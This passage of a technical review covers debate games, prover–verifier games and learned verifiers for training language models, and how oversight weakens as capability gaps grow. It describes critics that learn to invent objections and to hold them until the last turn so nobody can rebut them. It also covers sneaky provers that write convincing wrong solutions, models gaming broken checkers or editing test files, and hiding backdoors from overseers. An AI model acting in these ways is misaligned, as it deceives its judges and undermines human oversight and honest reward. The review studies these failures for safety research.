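| More convincing against correct answers | 10% | 30% | −0.2 | 22% |

Replacing the mild critic with the harsh one nearly halves the judge's accuracy and leaves J unchanged.

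Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for a whole training run. In their simplest model, the share of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, and σ, the spread of the rewards, appears because their training method divides by it. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a smaller J only slows this. If J is zero, p drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python and corrupted its rewards at random, learning reversed at about J = 0, as the formula predicts.

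False rejections also seem to do less damage than false acceptances. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, compares two of those Python runs, both with a J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 under clean rewards.

This fits the MATH experiment, whose researchers suggest that the proposer had an incentive to give its best answer even when it would probably lose. But they plotted the judge's accuracy and false rejections, not J, so relative reward is a likely but unmeasured explanation.

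### When the differences vanish or reverse

When a critic wins nearly every debate, the judge rejects almost all of the proposer's answers, which leaves few differences in reward to learn from. If the judge accepts 2% of answers whether they are right or wrong, a group of eight answers has an 85% chance of containing only rejections, and the proposer then learns nothing from that problem. The DeepMind critic seems to have come close to this point, since it won on almost every problem before the researchers limited its length. The 768-token cap and short runs may have kept the MATH critic from getting that far.

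J can also stay positive while training goes wrong, because it averages over all wrong answers. Suppose correct answers score 0.3 and most wrong ones score 0.1, but a few wrong answers that declare the problem flawed score 0.6 because the critic has no good reply to them. Correct answers still score higher than wrong ones on average, but the update reinforces the answers that declare the problem flawed, so they become more common.

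Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect by training small models on arithmetic with deliberately broken checkers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy stopped rising too early but did not collapse. The outcome depended on how often the model's answers contained the word at the start of training and whether those answers tended to be better or worse than the rest. The checker's initial error rate did not predict it.

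False rejections did less harm, even when they followed a pattern. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, though later than usual. A proposer might learn to avoid whatever its critic attacks. But the broken checker always made the same mistake, whereas a critic in training can change its objections. Egashira and colleagues point out that a checker that rejects everything in one subject gives the model no useful signal there. A critic that could always win on geometry would also leave the proposer without a useful signal in that subject, and progress in algebra could hide the problem.

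### Why the critic stops being honest

The critic gets the same reward for a false objection as for a true one if it persuades the judge. If 80% of the proposer's answers are correct and the judge is accurate, an honest critic can win at most 20% of its debates. The critic can get the remaining reward only by convincing the judge that correct answers are wrong, and that share grows as the proposer improves. The MATH experiment is close to the worst case because it uses a strong model on familiar problems. The critic in this setup has to oppose the proposer even when the proposer is right, whereas both players in the 2018 game could give the same answer, so neither had to argue against the truth.

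A critic that speaks last can raise false objections more safely because nobody can answer them. In the back-stab, the critic agrees at first, so the proposer has nothing to rebut in its reply, and then attacks when the proposer has no turns left. The two extra turns were meant to test the critic's claims, but the critic uses them to avoid rebuttal.

It is less clear that judges favour whoever speaks last. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight language models an answer that conflicted with one the models had already given. The models switched to the new answer more often when a user presented it as a follow-up than when they compared the two answers side by side. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to switch, even when the reasoning was wrong. The effect may be weaker for a debate judge, which reads a finished transcript and has no earlier answer to abandon.

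Human judges showed the opposite order effect. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories. They were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain the gap. It gives better evidence that empty rhetoric works. Rewriting one side's speeches with jargon, padding, fallacies or repeated early framing moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one model judge, which is a mild version of the selection that training applies to a critic.

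### Penalising false objections

The paper on the MATH experiment suggests a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. The proposer would have a reason to call every objection spurious, so someone else has to rule on it, and the weak judge has already been fooled. The rule would work better if the critic had to name a particular step, because a judge can check whether line 3 divides by zero far more easily than whether a solution is "not sufficient".

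In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested a related penalty on a model that scores mathematical proofs. The model's reward originally depended on matching an expert's score, so it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. They trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to rate whether the claimed errors existed and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by that rating. A correct score backed by an invented error could then earn no reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before.

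The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the rating, so some of that rise may reflect a model learning to satisfy it. The meta-verifier had learned from criticisms that experts graded by hand. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) relies on experts more directly, since its meta-verifier compares each claimed error with their annotations and turns the result into a training reward. Both systems show that a penalty can reduce invented errors when experts provide the standard. Neither had a critic trying to win a debate, so they don't show whether the penalty would still work in that setting.

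The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a critic gains 1 for a real objection and loses L for a false one, and the ruling is always accurate. If it thinks an objection has probability q of being real, objecting pays only when

q > L / (1 + L)

With L = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with L = 9 it is 90%, so the heavier penalty would silence a critic that is 80% sure it has found an error. It would do even more harm with obfuscated arguments, whose flaw the critic can't locate.

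### Changing who speaks last

The same researchers also suggest having both players write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic can't tailor its closing speech to the proposer's reply. But the critic could still agree at first and attack only at the end, and the proposer's final statement would again have nothing to answer. Simultaneous statements would therefore need a ban on new objections in the last round, much as the detective debates barred new evidence from the rebuttals. The judge or a program would have to enforce the ban, and a critic could try to pass off a new objection as an old one. Simultaneous statements are impossible in a two-turn debate, because the critic has to read the solution before criticising it.

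Nobody appears to have trained debaters in a game where both sides make their final statements simultaneously. The closest evidence is DeepMind's three-turn game, which gave the proposer the last word and made a weakened judge more reliable. Its critic still bluffed, so the change limited the damage from dishonesty without removing the incentive for it.

### Letting both players win

A critic that could earn reward by confirming a correct answer would have less reason to attack it. The simplest version, which rewards both players whenever the judge accepts the answer, fails because the critic does best by praising everything, and the judge loses the objections it needs to catch mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that neither allowing draws nor telling the critic to be honest helped. The critics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* could choose their side, but they weren't being trained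 for reward.

The difficulty shows in how Lechner and colleagues define the two games. In the competitive game, the proposer's loss is the number of rounds in which the verdict differs from its answer, which developers can count. In the cooperative game, both players try to minimise the number of rounds in which the answer is wrong, which developers can count only if they already know the answers.

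Developers might know the correct answers to some problems. Egashira and colleagues switched between a broken checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was mostly enough for models whose accuracy had stalled to recover, but the model that had learned the "python" trick needed it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trick and combined it with correct working. Developers could similarly include problems with known answers and reward the critic for being right on them. They would hope that honesty learned on these problems carries over to the others, though a model that can recognise which problems have an answer key could learn to be honest only on those.

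A better-designed reward also has to be learnable. DeepMind's critic improved only slowly when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth, and Guan and Hou saw no clear progress when they rewarded a small model for accurate probabilities. The MATH experiment has not settled whether fixes like these together make the game robust or whether each one just exposes a subtler failure.

### Does a dishonest critic matter?

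Developers would normally deploy only the proposer's first answer, so one view is that the critic's honesty doesn't matter. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies as long as the first answers are good. The MATH results give them some support, because accuracy rose while the critic was misleading the judge, and DeepMind's runs with a critic told to mislead offer similar support. On this view, an unfair critic tests the proposer harshly but usefully, and forcing it to be honest may do more harm than good.

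That case depends on correct answers keeping their lead over wrong ones, and a developer without an answer key can't tell whether they do. The proposer's win rate could fall in the same way whether the critic was exposing real errors, attacking all answers equally or starting to favour wrong ones. About 100 training steps on one set of problems are weak evidence of whether the lead would survive a much longer run.

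The critic's lies may also shape the answers that developers keep. A proposer facing constant complaints about missing rigour might learn to pad its solutions or answer imaginary objections in advance, and measuring final-answer accuracy would not reveal this. In DeepMind's design the same parameters play both roles, so the deployed model has also practised inventing quotations and errors. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that learned to hack their rewards became misaligned more broadly, but they did not test whether habits learned as the critic carry over to the proposer. Using a separate model for each role would reduce the risk of that happening.

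An untrained (frozen) critic would avoid the problem because it isn't optimized for a reward. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n results suggest that such a critic may be enough, but DeepMind's training runs suggest the opposite. The MATH experiment had not yet tested a proposer trained against a frozen critic, a comparison its researchers particularly wanted. If a frozen critic did as well as a trained one over a long training run, developers would have little reason to tolerate a critic that lies.

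## Training the checker together with the solver

In DeepMind's experiment, the critic was trained but the judge was frozen, so any mistake the judge made at the start could still be exploited at the end. Developers can also train the judge, using wrong answers it accepted from the policy as training examples for its next version. This requires a source other than the judge to establish that those answers are wrong, and how well these methods resist reward hacking depends mostly on that source.

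### The first prover–verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained two small neural networks together. The prover sees the whole problem and sends a message. The verifier, which is too limited to solve the problem alone, reads the message and answers yes or no. Training minimises two quantities:

verifier: −log P(correct answer)

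prover: −log P("yes")

Here P is the probability the verifier assigns to each answer. When the correct answer is "yes", the prover and verifier have the same objective. When it is "no", the prover gains by deceiving the verifier, so the verifier does best by relying only on messages it can check.

The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to whatever the messages reveal, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, and the prover then adapts, the equilibria are exactly the reliable proof systems. If both commit at once, the game can also reach an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores every message and the prover has no reason to send useful ones.

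In one test, the verifier had to judge a claim about the colour of a plus sign hidden in a grid of red and blue squares, but it could look at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the plus sign's position. When the claim was false, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected the claim.

A verifier can score well in training by spotting a giveaway in the prover's messages. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier, kept training the prover against it, and also optimised the messages directly. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover rejected none of the false claims.

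### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, played a version of this game at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. Each round works as follows:

1. The verifier trains on correct and wrong solutions to the same problems and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The verifier is frozen, and the prover trains against it by reinforcement learning. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles at random: helpful (solve the problem) or sneaky (write a convincing wrong solution).
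3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models restart from their original parameters.

The reward that worked best compares each solution's verifier score with the batch average. The table shows this reward for solutions that score 0.5 above average.

| Solution | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.5 above average | +0.5 | −0.5 |
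| Wrong, 0.5 above average | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average or below, correct or wrong | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier can therefore earn the helpful prover less than a convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the two roles then developed different styles, so the verifier could do well by recognising which role had written a solution, without learning to find mistakes.

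Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its wrong solutions changed. An early one answered a question about lemonade sales with a rambling essay on the seller's lack of a plan. A later one calculated how many gallons of paint would cover 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon. It gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875 and so rounded up to four gallons instead of three, but it made no other errors.

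Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate sneaky provers to attack the verifier from each round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. With a thousandth, some attacks succeeded until round 4. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust either, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

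Another version is closer to ordinary training against a judge. The prover was assigned no role and maximised the verifier's score until its own accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier then trained on labelled solutions from that run. This collapse generally came later in each round, and some verifiers eventually withstood all 8,000 steps. Yet they did not always do better against sneaky provers trained with a different reward, which suggests that retraining fixed the weaknesses the first prover had exploited but could leave others.

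Every training problem had a known answer, which was used to label the verifier's examples and determine whether the prover had fulfilled its role. With known answers, developers could simply reward correct answers, but the game adds legibility, meaning that a weaker reader can check the solution.

### The accuracy cost of legibility

Rewarding the prover only for correct answers made its solutions grow longer, solve the same problem several ways and eventually become largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right.

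To measure how easily people could check the solutions, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness as its training went on. With the helpful prover from the game, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds, and by the end its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's. Nobody had trained the prover on human judgements, so training it to write solutions that a small model could check had also made them easier for people to check.

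The evidence that people also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Training for legibility also lowered accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments at about 60% for the prover trained in the game and 80% for the one trained only to be correct. One likely reason is that the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. A model may need false starts and shortcuts to find an answer, but the verifier's score discourages them. The helpful and sneaky provers also shared parameters, which may have lowered the helpful one's accuracy late in each round.

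Kim and Lee separate the two jobs. They first train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it and train a translator to rewrite its finished solutions for a small verifier. The translator also has two roles:

- The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, whether it is right or wrong, and earns reward for convincing the verifier when it is right.
- The sneaky translator sees the correct answer and earns reward for a convincing solution that ends in a different one.

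The solver and translator were both Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the faithful translator on 56.9%. The researchers' own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%.

The translator only has to copy the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time, so a match between the two is almost guaranteed. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, although they observed that the solutions became shorter and better structured. They note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

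When solving and translating are separate jobs, the solver never trains against the verifier, so the verifier can't distort the solver's reasoning, but it can't improve the solver's reward either. On a task without an answer key, the solver would need another training signal. A clear translation shows only that the answer can be justified, and the solver may have reached it another way.

### Critics that learn from planted errors

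Trained checkers can also examine one step of reasoning at a time. Labelling steps by hand is slow, so *SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates errors automatically. A "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step from a maths solution to include a subtle mistake, and a critic judges whether the step is right. If the critic catches the mistake, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the mistake, the rewards are reversed.

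The generator may label a rewritten step as wrong when it is still correct, so a third model tries to finish the solution several times from both the original step and the rewritten one. Chen and colleagues count the rewritten step as wrong only if this model succeeds in at least 75% of its attempts from the original and in none from the rewritten step. Without this check in the generator's reward, the share of its steps that made the solver fail dropped to 12.1%.

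The critic started as Qwen2.5-7B and first learned from PRM800K, a set of maths solutions with human-labelled steps. Two rounds of the game then raised its accuracy on PRM800K's test questions from 71.0% to 75.8%.

| Critic | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: errors caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
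| After round 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After round 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On PRM800K, the first round of training made the critic too harsh, and the second corrected this. On DeltaBench, the critic's average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but the share of wrong steps it accepted also rose, from 36% to 47%. Judged by Youden's J, the rate at which it accepts correct steps minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, the trained critic would give a better training signal on both sets. On DeltaBench, however, it would also let through more wrong steps for a policy to exploit.

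The generator and critic had to be well matched for training to help. After one round, the generator beat the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy on a third benchmark from 76.8% to 72.0%. Training on games between the same generator and the older critic, which the generator beat 32.5% of the time, raised accuracy to 77.7%. Chen and colleagues used the finished critic to guide other models' searches for answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work as the reward for training a policy.

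The labels are also only an indirect measure of whether a step is correct. A correct but confusing step could be labeled "wrong" because it misled the solver, while an error that the solver corrects without comment would never enter the training data.

In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train the solver to weigh criticism. A helpful critic points out the mistake if the solver's first answer is wrong, and a misleading critic invents one if it is right. The solver doesn't know which critic it faces, and earns reward for correcting a wrong answer and slightly more for keeping a right one. All rewards depend on the answer key. Two rounds of this training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 49.4% to 51.7% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Similar training might help a judge resist invented objections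 like those in the MATH experiment, but Wang and colleagues trained only solvers and critics.

### Checking proofs without an answer key

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so DeepSeekMath-V2, the system whose meta-verifier penalises invented errors, starts from experts' scores: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Its verifier learns to predict these scores, then supplies the reward for training a model that writes proofs.

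Shao and colleagues found that this model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They made it assess each proof it wrote and set its reward, for output in the right format, at

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the model predicts the verifier's score and gives real reasons for it. A model can earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it admits the proof is worthless, but it earns nothing if it calls the proof complete. This makes the model honest by the verifier's standard, so if both miss a flaw, the model can still earn the full reward.

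As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and further checks confirm or dismiss the problems it reports. If enough analyses are confirmed, the proof receives the lowest score among them. If none finds a real problem, the proof receives a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

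Repeated checks can catch errors that the verifier detects only occasionally. If the verifier has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw each time it examines a proof, 64 independent examinations would all miss it only about once in 1,000 times. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, a proof with that flaw gets a 1 no matter how many times it is examined, and the next verifier learns to accept more proofs like it.

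The final results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. Experts graded the system's competition proofs and found it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. These were the best proofs from a long search, in which the verifier examined each candidate up to 64 times, so they are weaker evidence of the quality of a typical proof. Only the final verifier graded the proofs for the researchers' own set of problems.

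### When one model solves and checks

Several systems from 2026 update the solver and checker together, often as a single model. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier's errors increased as the solver improved. Updating both reduced the errors and improved results on all five benchmarks.

However, sharing parameters creates new ways for a model to earn reward without improving its answers. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model answers a prompt and then marks its own answer against a checklist. An update meant to improve the answers can also make the model more likely to mark any item "yes". Training the checker on examples with known labels reduced this inflation but did not fully prevent it, so the method also penalises "yes" verdicts on items the answer fails.

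*V1* (2026) describes a failure in which the checker's reward makes the solver worse. If the checker trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the model can start writing empty solutions, because they are the easiest to recognise as wrong. In *V1*, the rewards for both the solver and the checker are based on test cases, and the checker gets no reward for giving a solution a middling score.

Even when the correct label is known, a checker rewarded only for saying "right" or "wrong" can get a lot of reward by guessing from superficial patterns. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) points this out for models that check images, and has the checker draw a box around the error so that a simple rule can compare the box with the correct location.

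Other systems replace the answer key. *CoVerRL* (2026) treats the model's most common answer as correct and trains a verifier to filter out cases where the majority is wrong. In one run with a small Llama model, over 90% of the rewards were accurate. But the verifier learns from the same majority votes it has to correct, so it could learn an error that most attempts share. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains the solver alongside a discriminator, a second model that learns from human examples. If the solver edits a test file to make the tests pass, the discriminator might penalise the edit because it doesn't look like a human programmer's repair. It might also penalise a good solution that no human would have written.

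### Learned verifiers and sound ones

All of these checkers learn from examples and can be wrong on new ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes guarantees about a checker's average error from guarantees that hold against every strategy a prover could use. This difference matters for reward hacking because training pushes the solver toward cases where the checker fails, even rare ones.

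Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, try to bring a learned verifier closer to the stronger guarantee. They show that Anil and colleagues' equilibrium result can fail when the players have a wider choice of strategies. In their own game, the verifier can ask several rounds of questions, and its loss is its worst-case error. They prove that the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first are exactly the valid proof systems.

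Their experiments could only approximate this. GPT-4o argued about whether a program met its specification, and GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, learned from labelled examples. Half the programs contained a small planted bug. Questioning one or two provers improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Using two provers led to the largest reduction in cases that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety and point out that it trains a strong model partly to mislead a weaker one.

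A learned verifier can avoid false acceptances under strong assumptions. The method in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) starts with a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It discards those that disagree with the training examples and accepts a solution only if all the remaining verifiers accept it. The perfect verifier is never discarded, so no faulty solution can pass. However, the number of examples in the guarantee grows in proportion to the length of the list. A list of every possible setting of even a tiny network with 100 on-or-off parameters would have about 10^30 entries.

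The alternative is to write the verifier by hand and prove that it works. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed program that the answer is right. The program is sound, meaning that it accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s. If it accepts the model's answers with probability β, then the model's answers are correct with probability at least β − s. For example, if the program accepts 95% of the answers and s is 1%, at least 94% of the answers are correct.

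Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer correct. For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. A proof can state that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 1 × 84, so it can't be larger than 6. A program can check this with a few arithmetic operations. If the model answers 12, the check fails because 12 doesn't divide 30. If it answers 3, it can't give a matching equation, because adding and subtracting multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

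A policy rewarded by a sound verifier earns almost no reward for wrong answers, however long it trains. The verifier never needs updating, because a mathematical proof guarantees its soundness even on answers nobody has seen yet. But the policy may earn no reward until it learns to write valid proofs, so Amit and colleagues also train it on examples of successful exchanges with the verifier.

### Proof checkers and the wrong statement

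Proof checkers such as Lean extend this approach to most of mathematics. Lean takes a formal statement and a proof, and checks whether each step follows by fixed rules. Confident language, invented endorsements and appeals to authority have no effect, because none of them is a valid step. Developers must also reject proofs that add new assumptions or contain Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, but a program can detect both.

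Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose a model has to write a sorting program and prove that it works. If the statement requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

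When people write the formal statements in advance and check them carefully, the policy has little room to exploit a mismatch between the statement and the original problem. The risk grows if the policy also translates each problem into Lean, since it can then earn reward by choosing a statement that is easier to prove. Someone has to compare the translation with the original request, and the policy could persuade that person or model to accept a bad translation. Much other work has no formal statement at all, and Hammond and Adam-Day designed their game for tasks that are impractical to formalize.

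Still, comparing a short statement with a request is usually much less work than checking a long proof, and a critic could make the comparison easier. A judge who had overlooked the gap in the sorting example would probably see it once the critic mentioned the empty list.

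## Supervising models more capable than their judges

A sound proof checker remains reliable however capable the model being trained becomes, but most tasks have no such checker, so a person or a weaker model must judge the work. Experiments with weaker judges have mostly used modest gaps in ability. To supervise models far more capable than their judges, developers need to know how quickly oversight deteriorates as the gap grows. They also need to know what they could infer about a model trained with an accurate reward, because a model can earn reward for good behaviour without having good aims.

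### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger model that tries to deceive it. The paper uses four games. In Mafia, adapted from the party game, a hidden traitor tries to avoid exposure. In Debate, the stronger model argues for a wrong answer. In Backdoor Code, it hides a security flaw in a program. In Wargames, the two compete in a military simulation.

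They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer has rating R_o and the stronger model has rating R_s, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_s − R_o)/400))

Reward models use this formula for human preferences, on a different scale. The overseer has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower.

Each model has a general Elo for its overall ability and a separate Elo for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues found that a model's Elo in a role stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises roughly linearly with general Elo, and flattens again once the model has mastered the role. The slope of that rise determines how much of a general lead carries over to the game. If a model leads its overseer by 400 points in general Elo but by only 100 in a particular game, the overseer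 still wins 36% of the time.

One way to supervise a much more capable model is to use a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues estimated that, with a 400-point gap in general capability, such chains would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The estimated rates were lower for stronger systems.

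A chain helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight for equally capable models. Suppose the overseer's role adds 400 points, so that an overseer beats an equally capable model 91% of the time, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins every contest, and the table shows the chance of that.

| General gap | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
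|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% | 37% |
| 800 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |

More steps make each contest easier but add more chances to fail, so the best number of steps depends on the gap. Without the 400-point advantage, even two steps do worse than one. The overseer would win 24% of contests at a gap of 200 points, so its chance of winning two in a row is about 6%, compared with 9% for a single step.

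These success rates don't directly measure the quality of a training signal. An overseer that misses half of all backdoors is a poor safeguard for a single important release, but a judge that misses half of all wrong answers can still improve a policy if it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The models in these games also weren't trained to evade their overseers, and such training could lower the rates. The format of the exchange affects the results too, since a rebuttal made up for much of what DeepMind's weakened judge lacked.

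### Critics weaker than the model they advise

A weak supervisor might also help without grading anything. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model commented on a strong model's answer, and the strong model then revised it. The comment might only mention an overlooked condition or a boundary case that needs checking. The strong model can then use its own knowledge to find the problem, so the comment doesn't need to contain the solution or identify every error.

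This setup requires less of the critic than the debates that Elasky and colleagues studied. In those debates, the judge relied on the critic's opinion, so the critic had to tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. Here the strong model reads the criticism and can ignore it.

Jin and colleagues first tested the idea without training either model. A 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model advised a 14-billion-parameter one on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Qwen3-1.7B advised Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). In the last two columns, a question counts as solved if any of 16 final answers is right.

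| Test | One answer, no critic | One answer, weak critic | Any of 16, no critic | Any of 16, weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The gain on AIME is two problems out of 60. The larger gains for 16 answers are also less useful than they look, because someone still has to identify the right answer among the 16.

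The comparison also gives the version with a critic more computation, since the strong model writes each answer twice. It is fairer to compare eight revised answers with 16 unrevised ones, which take the same number of attempts by the strong model. The critic then still raises scores on GPQA (86.4% against 83.8%) and IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%), but slightly lowers them on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%).

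Some of the gain probably comes from the chance to revise, whatever the critic writes. To test the effect of bad advice, Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, where they could find them. On IFEval, the strong model still solved 88.0% of the tasks in 16 attempts with this advice, about 10 points more than with no critic. On GPQA, it did slightly worse with such advice than with no critic. Jin and colleagues did not report how well the strong model does when it revises without any criticism, which would separate the effect of revising from the effect of the critique.

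They then trained the strong model to answer as if it had already read useful criticism. In each round, the strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises them, and the strong model revises them. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant. For each critique that passes, training minimises

Σ KL(π(next token | question) ‖ π(next token | question, critique))

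Both sets of probabilities also depend on the preceding tokens in the answer, and the sum runs over every token. The second set comes from a frozen copy of the same model with the critique in its context. This method gives a target for every token, rather than one number for the whole answer as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so it can indicate which parts of the answer should change.

On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and was still 68.7% at the last measurement. The result for science questions is much weaker. With Qwen3-1.7B advising Qwen3-4B, accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The 42.7% comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen by its score on the same questions, so it probably overstates the gain.

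The filter also requires an answer key to identify which revised answers are correct. The weak model supplies the advice, but the key determines which advice the strong model learns from. Without a key, a judge would have to select the advice, and training would again favour whatever convinces the judge. Weak critics may help a strong model use its knowledge better, but Jin and colleagues' experiments don't show that a weak supervisor can replace the answer key.

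### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what else developers would need to trust a model if they had an accurate reward for training it. A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely for a particular purpose. This one was written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, and Geoffrey Irving is a co-author.

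The system is a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company, and the danger is that it might sabotage research, for instance by faking results. It works in an offline data centre, where it can run any code for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A separate copy of the model discusses ideas with the staff but can't run code.

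Debate trains the agent to give correct answers, which is how Buhl and colleagues define honesty. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. **Accurate reward:** a model that plays the debate game about as well as possible gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
2. **Convergence:** training finds that way of playing.
3. **Exploration:** the model does not deliberately avoid strategies that would earn it more reward.
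4. **Low stakes:** a few wrong answers or bad actions can't cause a disaster, and continued training keeps them rare.

### Is the reward accurate?

Nobody can check a superhuman researcher's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which every possible argument and counterargument is written out and people judge the end of every line of debate. Running this procedure would take far too much work. If debate reliably reaches the same conclusions as the procedure, and those conclusions are mostly true, then debate rewards true answers.

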